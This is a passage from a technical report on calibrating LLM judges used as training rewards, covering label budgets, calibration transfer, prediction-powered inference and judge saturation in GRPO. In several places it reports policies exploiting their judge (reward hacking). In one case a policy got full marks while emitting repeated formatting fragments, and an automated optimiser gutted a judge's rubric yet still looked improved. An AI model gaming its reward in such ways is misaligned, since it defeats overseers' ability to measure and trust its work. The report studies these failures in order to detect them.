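A larger share of answers was correct in code than in any other subject, so a change of base rate alone would have made the judge too cautious on code. Instead, the judge scored about 31% of the wrong programs above 0.9, compared with about 3% of the wrong mathematical answers. The paper's explanation is that a judge that only reads a program can't see the unusual input that makes the code fail.

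A new Platt fit on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE for code from 0.142 to 0.090. The probabilities became better calibrated, but the judge did not get better at detecting faulty programs. Agnihotri and Kapoor also propose, but have not yet tried, a refit on 100 answers to hard mathematics problems.

Applying a calibration map to another subject can make calibration worse. Fitting on mathematics lowered their own judge's ECE in all four other subjects but raised the softmax judge's in all four. This is probably because their judge's map had a slope of 1.04 and so did little except shift the log odds, while the softmax judge's map, with a slope of 0.72, also compressed them.

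Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested moving a calibration between tasks on a larger scale, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task. In their main experiment, with eight small judges, a Platt fit from one task gave a worse Brier score on another than no fit in 34% of cases. With four somewhat larger judges, whose original probabilities were better, this happened in 55% of cases. Fitting a single parameter on just 16 labels from the new task reduced the share to 9% in the main experiment. Each Platt fit used only 24 labels, so some of the failures come from noisy fits rather than from the change of task.

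They also tested a method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores and adjusts the map to match. In simulations where only the base rate changed, it improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real task changes, it did worse than the judge's original probabilities in 49% of cases. A new task evidently changes more than the base rate, so a team should check the judge's sensitivity and specificity on new answers before applying the intercept formula.

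A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change even when the judge and the questions stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

| Subject | Judge | J on Qwen's answers | J on Gemma's answers |
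|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The differences between the two models could be chance in mathematics, but they were large in biology, mainly because both judges marked many of Gemma's wrong answers as correct. Bias toward models from the judge's own family can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large, which is from a different family than Gemma, made the same mistake.

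Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology. But when Fiedler corrected both models' pass rates with one shared pair of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points less accurate with Gemma 4 as the judge. A team that compares a late checkpoint with an early one faces the same risk. If the late checkpoint's mistakes are more convincing, using error rates measured on the early one can even reverse the apparent direction of the change.

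A change in the base rate can also offset a change in the judge's errors, leaving the calibration of a grade the same. Suppose training raises the medical policy's base rate from 50% to 80%, while the share of unacceptable answers that get a 9 grows from 10% to 40% and the share that get a 5 falls from 60% to 30%. A 9 still means an 86% chance of being acceptable, as it did in the old map, but the AUROC has fallen from 0.825 to 0.63. A team that checked only the calibration of the 9s would see no change, although the judge had become much worse at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

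### Reconciling the two studies

Singh and colleagues found that trained judges do worse on stronger models' answers, while Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a calibration carried over to a new policy. The results don't conflict, because the studies tested different things.

| | Singh and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels changed | The judge's weights | Two parameters of a map |
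| What the judge returned | A choice between two answers | A probability for one answer |
| What changed afterwards | The author, from weak to strong models | The author, and in one run the difficulty |
| Base rate | Always one correct answer in two | Different from that of the calibration set |
| What could fail | Ranking | Probabilities and ranking |

Singh and colleagues couldn't measure the effects of a changed base rate on their judges, because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. An increasing Platt curve leaves the judge's ranking unchanged, so it can't make stronger answers easier to rank. Agnihotri and Kapoor's good result therefore depended on a judge that could already grade the policy's answers.

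The two studies therefore suggest that a few new labels can correct the map when the success rate changes, but that the team has to improve the judge itself when the mistakes become harder to recognise. It can do this with new examples of those mistakes, a better rubric or a stronger model. Neither study tested a judge with a tuned prompt or rubric, but a rubric that names the common mistakes of an early policy could plausibly go out of date just as a fine-tuned judge does.

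A calibration may not carry over to a policy that is the same model as the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested separately whether a calibration carried over to each new policy on a programming task. The calibration failed for the policy that used the same model as the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Including policies like this one made the estimates' errors two to three times as large.

### When to draw fresh responses

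Before paying for new labels, a team can try to reuse the old ones by giving each old response a weight w, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Responses that have become more likely then count for more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used such weights to retrain a conventional reward model at intervals during training. This significantly improved summarisation and chat policies without new labels.

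Weighting can't supply responses that the old set lacks. If a few responses carry most of the weight, the set is worth much less than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The table shows how the effective size of 300 labelled responses changes as the policy moves further from its starting model, which corresponds to a smaller β. The sizes are calculated under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

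| Source of the 300 responses | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.05 | Policy at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 300 | 225 | 108 |
| Policy at β = 0.05 | | 300 | 192 |

Renewing the calibration set once, early in the run, makes the greatest difference. At β = 0.02, a set sampled from the starting model is worth 12 labels, while one sampled from the policy at β = 0.1 is worth 108. Waiting to sample until β = 0.05 raises the figure to 192, but the team then trains for longer with a poorly tested judge.

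Effective sample sizes will be lower in practice. The theorem lets the policy change only in ways that affect the judge's score, but real training also changes wording and length, and over hundreds of words these changes can make the weights extremely uneven. Afrin and Shihab estimated weights with a classifier that compared the text of two tasks. The classifier separated the tasks almost perfectly, so the old task had hardly any examples like those in the new one. Yet after the usual trimming of extreme values, the weights were nearly equal rather than uneven, and weighting had no effect. A high effective sample size from trimmed weights is therefore not evidence that the old calibration set still fits.

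None of these studies compares schedules for renewing an LLM judge's calibration set. The calculation supports timing renewals by how far the policy has moved rather than by a fixed number of steps, because 100 steps can change one policy far more than another. A reasonable plan is to draw fresh responses early in the run, again whenever the effective sample size has roughly halved, and immediately if a warning sign appears.

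Some warning signs need no labels:

- **More scores fall outside the familiar range.** By definition, 10% of the calibration responses score above the set's 90th percentile. If 30% of the policy's responses now do, the judge is working where the team has few labels. In the failed case in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, 31% of the scores lay below the old 10th percentile.
- **Two judges drift apart.** If the training judge's average score rises while that of an unrelated judge stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the training judge.
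- **The form of the answers changes.** A sudden increase in length, headings or repeated phrases suggests a new strategy, which may or may not be a good one.

None of these signs can prove that a calibration still holds. Afrin and Shihab show why with a simple case. Suppose every new answer gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any probability of being correct that the team assigns to that score will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one case.

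A calibration may also not carry over even when the overall success rate is the same in the old and new data. In another of their examples, half the answers have a stated probability of 0.25 of being correct and half have 0.75. These probabilities are right in the old data but reversed in the new data, where 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct. The overall success rate is 50% in both. In their experiments, the difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to the harm from moving a map from one to the other (a correlation of 0.25, and 0.09 with a second generator).

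The team therefore needs fresh labels on a random sample of the policy's current answers, as well as on those that look suspicious. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed but the average probability is wrong, a new intercept is enough. If the judge now passes a larger share of the unacceptable answers, a new calibration map can make its probabilities accurate again, but it won't make the judge better at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

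### What to keep from the old set

The labels in a calibration set stay accurate longer than its proportions do. An answer that gave a dangerous dose in the first week still gives a dangerous dose in the tenth, unless medical guidance has changed. But how often the policy writes such an answer changes, and this affects the calibration map and any average.

Rare responses, such as excellent answers, near misses and known exploits, are worth keeping for the whole run because they are the hardest to find. The medical team can test every new version of the judge on them to check that it hasn't lost an ability earlier versions had. These responses should stay out of the sample used to fit the map, because their proportions don't reflect how often the policy produces them.

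The calibration set can leave out most ordinary weak answers from early checkpoints, because Singh and colleagues' judges did only slightly worse on weak answers after training only on strong ones. It should keep some for hard prompts, where the policy still fails often and Lyu and colleagues saw it exploit the judge.

The team should keep most of the prompts in the calibration set and collect new answers from the current policy. It can then compare old and new answers to the same prompt, without mistaking a change in the prompts for a change in the policy. When the team adds prompts to the training run, it should add some of them to the calibration set.

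If the judge is a fine-tuned model, Singh and colleagues' results favour retraining it from its original weights over giving the old judge a short update. They did not test training on a mixture of old and new answers, which might preserve more of the judge's accuracy on both.

Changing the judge during a run also changes the reward, so the same version must score all answers to a prompt in the same step. Before the switch, the team should run both versions of the judge on the old and new labelled answers. If both versions do worse on the new answers, the answers have become harder to judge. If only the old version does worse on them, the update has worked.

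## How many labels are needed, and where should they go?

A hundred labels can be plenty for refitting a Platt curve but far too few for estimating the judge's accuracy on the policy's best answers. A Platt curve has only two parameters and every label helps to fit both, so Agnihotri and Kapoor got a useful refit from 100 labelled programs. Accuracy on the best answers is harder to estimate because only labels on those answers help.

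Suppose physicians label 50 random answers, and the judge's verdict matches theirs on 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of labels. Here the margin is 11 points. Only about five of the 50 answers will come from the policy's top tenth. If the judge is right on four of those five, the margin is 35 points and the interval runs up to an impossible 115%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for so few labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for small samples in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for shares like this one. For four out of five, it runs from 38% to 96%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 labels.

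The table gives rough label counts for several jobs. All but the first come from standard formulas.

| Job | Labels |
|---|---|
| Fit a Platt curve | About 100 |
| Estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 11 points | 50 from the group of answers in question |
| Estimate the same accuracy to within 5 points | 246 from that group |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a judge beats guessing, if it ranks 60% of pairs of excellent answers correctly | 194 pairs |
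| Show that the judge passes fewer than 1% of answers with a known flaw | About 300 such answers, none of which it passes |

Using more labels to fit the map from judge scores to human scores doesn't improve the judge's ranking. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 mapping methods on five datasets. Fourteen significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after mapping. Once the map fits well, further labels are better used for testing the judge or improving its rubric.

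### Labelling more of the top band

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 answers and 5% of them score 9 or more. A team that samples by score band has physicians label 100 answers from the top band and 100 from the rest. The judge agrees with the physicians on 60% of the top-band answers and 85% of the others.

The raw average is 72.5%, but that figure describes a policy with half its answers in the top band. Today's policy has only 5% there, so the estimate for it is

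0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 85% = 83.75%.

If training moves half the responses into the top band, agreement falls to 72.5% even if the judge's accuracy within each band stays the same. The actual drop could be larger, because training will have moved some of those responses into the top band by exploiting the judge's errors.

The next table compares this allocation with 200 labels drawn at random, about ten of which would fall in the top band. The entries are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

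| Allocation of 200 labels | Agreement for today's policy | Agreement once half the answers are in the top band | Agreement within the top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ±5.1 | ±15.4 | ±30 |
| 100 in the top band, 100 elsewhere | ±6.7 | ±5.9 | ±9.6 |

Equal allocation gives slightly less precise estimates for today's policy and far more precise ones for the later policy. To minimise the margin of error for an average, a team should give each band labels in proportion to its share of the responses multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Under this rule, the top band gets about 13 of the 200 labels for today's policy and 116 for the later one. If the set has to last through training, it is better to base the allocation on the later policy.

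If the 100 top-band answers consist of four answers to each of 25 questions, and the grades are fine enough to rank those four, they also provide 150 pairs for checking the judge's ranking. Some pairs share an answer, so the 150 pairs provide less information than 150 independent ones.

### Separate labels for tuning, fitting and testing

A judge usually looks better on the labels used to improve it than on new ones. A team should therefore split its labels into three separate sets: one for tuning the prompt or rubric, one for fitting the map, and one for the final test. Arawjo warns that even reading the judge's disagreements with the labels and adjusting its prompt counts as tuning.

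All answers to a prompt should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, a rubric that physicians refined on one answer about chest tightness would be tested on another answer to the same question, which would make the final test too easy.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example of how much a judge's agreement with reference ratings can drop beyond the items used to tune it. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The judge's rating exactly matched the reference for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched 12 of them but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers rated only the 15 tuning directories, and a model that Wahi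 had tuned to their ratings labelled the rest.

Wahi also reports six rounds of changes to this judge, all scored on the 54 directories. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
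| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for code with subscription leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The counts are too small to support Wahi's firm conclusion that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and only the change in output order helped. At best, round 6 corrected five of round 5's ratings and spoiled none, and chance alone would produce a result that one-sided 6% of the time. The first five rounds differ by at most two directories, so a modest benefit from a better rubric could easily have been missed. Still, the lower average error in round 6 is consistent with the matches, and asking for reasons first takes little extra effort.

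An early prototype of the same process kept a broken judge because it compared versions by their average error. The model had replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing usable ratings and the software filled in a default rating of 3 everywhere. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A team that tunes a judge automatically should therefore also measure how well it ranks answers.

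How many labels each part needs depends on how much the team has to fit. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studies panels of up to seven judges. It suggests a default split of about 1:2:1 between labels for ordering the judges, fitting a rule that combines their verdicts, and choosing among the fitted rules. The simpler rules average the verdicts or give each judge a weight. The most flexible rule, a joint table, makes a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that each choose between two answers can produce 128 combinations, so 100 labels leave many of the table's cells empty.

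Across four benchmarks and different numbers of labels, the simpler rules had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11. The table became worthwhile on artificial data where the correct answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. With 16 labels for fitting, 77% of the test cases had a combination that didn't appear in the fitting labels. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's squared error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061.

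Li found that a panel gives better probabilities if it keeps its weak judges. On RewardBench 2, the calibrated panel of all 174 reward models had less than half the log loss of the five most accurate ones (log loss penalises confident wrong probabilities most heavily). This is compatible with the previous point because Li's method learns a single reliability for each judge, so an extra judge adds one number to estimate, whereas in a joint table it at least doubles the number of possible combinations.

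The choice among fitted candidates needs labels too. According to Zhu and colleagues, the potential loss from picking a lucky candidate grows at most in proportion to

√(log(number of candidates) / number of validation labels).

By this formula, cutting the list from 42 candidates to five helps as much as collecting 2.3 times as many validation labels. A team with few labels should therefore compare a few rubrics it has reason to believe in, rather than dozens of automatic variants.

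The 1:2:1 ratio suits panels of judges, where fitting the combination rule can use many labels. A single judge with a Platt curve needs only about 100 labels for fitting, which leaves more for testing. If the medical team had 600 labels, which would take physicians 100 hours at ten minutes each, it could use 100 to tune the rubric, 100 to fit the curve and 400 for the final test. Half of the test labels could come from the top band and half from a random sample of the policy's answers.

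### Correcting thousands of scores with 200 labels

The 200 random test labels can also correct the judge's average over all the answers that nobody labelled. The method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the estimate in this form:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

The first sum covers the n unlabelled answers, and the second covers the m labelled ones. Ŷ is the judge's verdict and Y is the physician's, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. For example, the judge might pass 60% of the unlabelled answers and 61% of the labelled ones. If the physicians accept 51% of the labelled answers, the estimate is 60 − (61 − 51) = 50%. The same formula works for scores.

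PPI++, a refinement, gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = (1/m) Σ Yⱼ + λ((1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ Ŷⱼ)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The best λ is larger when the judge tracks the physicians more closely.

The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to a judge with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.7 specificity, when half of 10,000 answers are acceptable and physicians have labelled a random sample of 200.

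| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians' labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±9.1 |
| PPI | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (λ = 0.61) | ±5.5 |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. The paper proves that with large random samples its variance is always greater than PPI's. But PPI, unlike the older correction, needs a random sample of the answers whose average the team wants to know.

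The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge and the physicians. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where N is the total number of answers. For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.375, so the 200 labels are worth 316. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where it multiplies the labels by roughly 1.5, and that a judge below 0.2 adds almost nothing. Arawjo also advises at least 30 labels for each group that a team wants to compare.

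Comparing a judge's average scores for an early and a late checkpoint can mislead a team about which writes better answers, even when the judge agrees well with people overall. In an example that Arawjo built from synthetic data, new instructions made a model's feedback shorter and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25. But the judge favoured long answers, and its average score fell by 0.08 points, although its agreement with the human labels was high (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). With 15 human labels for each version, prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimated the improvement at 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

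Basic PPI assumes that the team chose the labelled answers at random. If the team sampled by score band, each label must count for the number of answers it represents, which in the earlier example is five in the top band and 95 elsewhere. If the team decides what to label next after seeing earlier labels, it needs a more elaborate version of PPI. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results.

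### When experts disagree

These calculations treat the physicians' labels as correct. Experts probably disagree most about excellent answers, because the obvious faults are gone and the remaining differences are small or a matter of taste. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared answers from six systems, several of them similar in quality. The experts agreed substantially more often when the analysis included only one strong, one middling and one weak system.

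Agreement statistics can also make experts seem more divided than they are. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people scored 100 answers from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, was 0.01 for faithfulness to the sources, 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved sources. But nearly every answer was faithful and got the top score for it. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce, and when almost all the scores are the same, chance would produce hardly any, so even a few disagreements can bring alpha close to 0. A team whose physicians give nearly every strong answer a 5 has the same problem, and would learn more by asking them which of two answers is better.

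Real disagreement among physicians makes judges harder to compare. Suppose physicians pick the wrong answer in 20% of close pairs, independently of the judge's mistakes. A judge that is right 70% of the time will agree with them on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs, and one that is right 60% of the time on 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

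A majority vote of three such physicians is wrong on only 10.4% of pairs, but it triples the cost of labeling. For comparing judges, 300 pairs with one label each are more useful than 100 pairs with three, if the team can find 300 suitable pairs. Excellent answers are rare, so the team may run out of them while physicians still have time to label, and repeated labels are then the best use of that time. The team needs some repeated labels anyway to measure how often its physicians disagree.

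Experts' standards can also shift as they grade, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. A physician might decide only after 40 answers that failing to say when to call an ambulance is a serious fault, so the first 40 labels follow a different standard from the rest. The team can use an initial batch to settle the criteria, regrade it, and only then start on the final test set. Having the physicians unknowingly regrade a few early answers later shows whether their standard is still changing.

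Some label errors come from data handling. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, the software that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. The automatic optimiser then deleted correct rules about tax clauses from the model's instructions, because following them lowered the model's score. Random label errors mostly add noise, but errors that all point the same way lead to wrong rules. Finding these errors takes little effort if someone reads the labels on which a good judge and the experts disagree.

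### Using scarce expert feedback during training

Experts can also explain their grades in writing, which gives the judge more to learn from than a number alone. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much a small amount of this feedback can help. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Each judge started as the same model as the policy. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, that wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100.

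They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then used the judge's scores as the reward and updated the judge with new expert feedback as the policy changed. The table shows what share of the improvement from direct training each approach achieved, and how many times fewer expert grades it used.

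| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped the weaker model but were no better than the original prompt for Haiku 4.5. Fine-tuning recovered the whole improvement for Haiku 4.5 with a tenth of the grades. The smaller of the two successful runs still used 3,000 grades to start with and 1,500 more at each update. Even with a single update, physicians would need 750 hours to produce those grades at ten minutes each. Fine-tuning on too few grades can also make the judge agree less with the expert, as it did at first in the story experiments. Ye and Benton recommend a first batch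 of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 grades.

Written feedback mattered more than the scores. A judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that also saw the scores. A judge that learned only to predict the scores, without writing any reasoning, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update, although it had as many examples as the largest story run. Some of this difference may come from the missing reasoning rather than the missing feedback, because Liu and colleagues' judges without reasoning also led to over-optimisation.

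In the rubric experiments, most of the expert's grades were used to check the judge. Writing a rubric took ten graded stories, while choosing among 20 candidate rubrics took 800, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. Writing the rubric from random examples, rather than from ones on which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, made no measurable difference.

To choose a rubric, Ye and Benton measured each candidate's *advantage correlation*, which is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's advantages over a group of answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the opening example, the judge scored four answers 5, 7, 7 and 9. If the expert gives them 40, 70, 50 and 60, the judge's advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the expert's are −1.34, 1.34, −0.45 and 0.45, and the correlation is 0.63. As in GRPO, only differences between answers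 to the same prompt affect the result.

Measuring the advantage correlation clearly takes on the order of 1,000 graded answers. The candidate rubrics' correlations varied by around 0.1 in either direction. If the true correlation is 0.3 for every prompt and each prompt has 16 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.07 with 800 grades and 0.18 with 100, so 100 grades can't reliably identify the best rubric.

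Among rubrics made in the same way, those with a higher correlation at the start of training usually trained better policies. But the correlation fell during training, and the expert's scores sometimes dropped while it was still positive. Their formula for predicting progress from the judge's and the expert's advantages mostly forecast gains even while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest this is because incoherent or overlong answers can make quality collapse much faster than it improves. They ran each method only once or twice, with a model in place of the human expert, so the savings for a team of physicians could be quite different.

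## How can one tell whether a judge will train a good policy?

The only sure way to tell is to train a policy with the judge and have people examine its answers. Quicker tests can rule out bad judges first, usually by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. But a judge can do well on such a set and still be a poor reward. In Liu and colleagues' runs, agreement with the gold judge didn't predict which judges the policies would exploit. A more basic problem is that a fixed set usually mixes good and bad answers to many prompts, while GRPO learns only from differences among answers to the same prompt.

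### Four good answers and three judges

Suppose the policy, late in training, writes four answers to the question about chest tightness. Physicians find all four acceptable and grade them 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. The table shows how three judges might score the answers and the advantages GRPO would compute from those scores.

| Physicians' grade | Saturated judge | Advantage | Discriminating judge | Advantage | Nearly saturated judge | Advantage |
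|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | −1.34 | 9.01 | +1.41 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 7 | −0.45 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 | +1.34 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | +0.45 | 8.99 | −1.41 |

With a pass mark of 5, all three judges pass all four answers, so each is 100% accurate against pass-or-fail labels. But the saturated judge gives the policy no training signal. The discriminating judge ranks the best two answers in the wrong order but still moves the policy towards them and away from the other two.

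The nearly saturated judge is the worst of the three. Its highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.02, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.007, so the worst answer still gets a full-sized advantage. Averaging over the judge's possible scores, as Liu and colleagues did, rarely leaves exact ties but can produce near-ties like these. A team can limit their effect by leaving out the division, so that small differences cause small updates, or by skipping groups whose scores barely differ.

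*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures exact ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that get the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. In one of the paper's examples, six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The tie rate is 15 out of 28 pairs, or 54%, but the group isn't uniform. GRPO would give each of the six tied answers an advantage of 0.47 and the answer that got 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy would learn to avoid the worst answer, but it wouldn't learn which of the six is best.

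When a judge gives every output in a group the same score, adding random noise to force a difference doesn't help, because the resulting update points in a random direction. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that write slides and interactive web pages for teaching. When its judge gave identical scores to a group of slides, the team added random amounts, up to 0.03 in either direction, to the advantages so that the update wouldn't be zero.

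A lack of spread in the scores can also come from the training prompts rather than the judge. The same team once restricted its training prompts to those written by a single model, hoping to reduce noise. The eight slides the policy produced for each prompt then began to receive similar scores, and within 200 steps the policy was worse than before reinforcement learning. Bringing back prompts in several styles fixed the problem.

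### The most accurate judge trained the worst policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' accuracy on a fixed set with training results. The judges were Qwen3 models that checked answers to science questions against a rubric, one criterion at a time. Some wrote out a verdict. Others were probes, simple classifiers that used the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer met the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels used to train the probes.

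The fixed set had 300 test questions with two answers each, a reference answer and one from a small model. The study measured the judges' accuracy by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 for a perfect judge. It then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge as the reward, using four answers per prompt and otherwise identical settings. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new prompts. Before training, the policy scored 0.232.

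| Judge | Accuracy on the fixed set | Trained policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate one trained the second best. The gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 test prompts, but the gap between the 1.7B probe and the 8B written verdicts could easily be chance. The comparison used only one training run per judge, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

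Xie and colleagues suggest saturation as the explanation. They looked at the rewards in eight groups of four answers from step 800, the step at which they compared the policies.

| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

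The 8B probe gave almost every answer the maximum score. If the run used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, score differences of 0.0005 still produced full-sized advantages, as with the nearly saturated medical judge. The policy would then have been trained on tiny differences that may have been unrelated to quality.

However, these figures come from the end of training. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge will also get full marks for everything, so the saturation may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. One answer from the policy trained with the 8B probe contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a score of 0. Measuring the spread at the start of training would have helped to separate the two explanations. The team also refitted the probes for training, on 500 labelled answers instead of 2,400, so the accuracies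 in the first table and the policy scores don't come from exactly the same probes.

More spread doesn't always produce a better policy. The written verdicts had three times the spread of the 1.7B probe, but the policy trained on them scored no higher. Spread can come from real differences in quality, consistent mistakes or random variation in the judge.

The fixed-set accuracy also depended on which models wrote the answers. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models to the test questions, the accuracy of the unchanged 1.7B probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Neither figure measures how well the probe ranked four answers from the policy it was training.

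### Finer scores and less accurate verdicts

Asking the judge for finer scores is a simple way to reduce ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges rate each rubric criterion as true or false, or on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with each of two judges, on medical and on scientific questions. They tested each trained policy on two sets of questions, which gives 16 comparisons. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the policies' answers. The team measured the judges' accuracy separately by comparing the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

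| | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Average gain from ratings (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Settings in which ratings were more accurate | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With gpt-oss-20b, ratings were less accurate in every setting, as measured by agreement with the stronger models, but they usually trained a better policy. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. These reductions could explain the better policies.

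The effect is small, though. Ratings did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, and at least that many wins would happen by chance about 23% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing, but the results on the two test sets for each policy aren't independent.

The study's other experiments give less reason to distrust accuracy. Checking all the criteria in one call saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and raised the uniformity rate in all eight. The resulting policies were better in only six of 16 comparisons, so accuracy, spread and policy quality tended to fall together. The smaller judge also became more lenient when it checked the criteria together, especially on criteria early and midway through the list.

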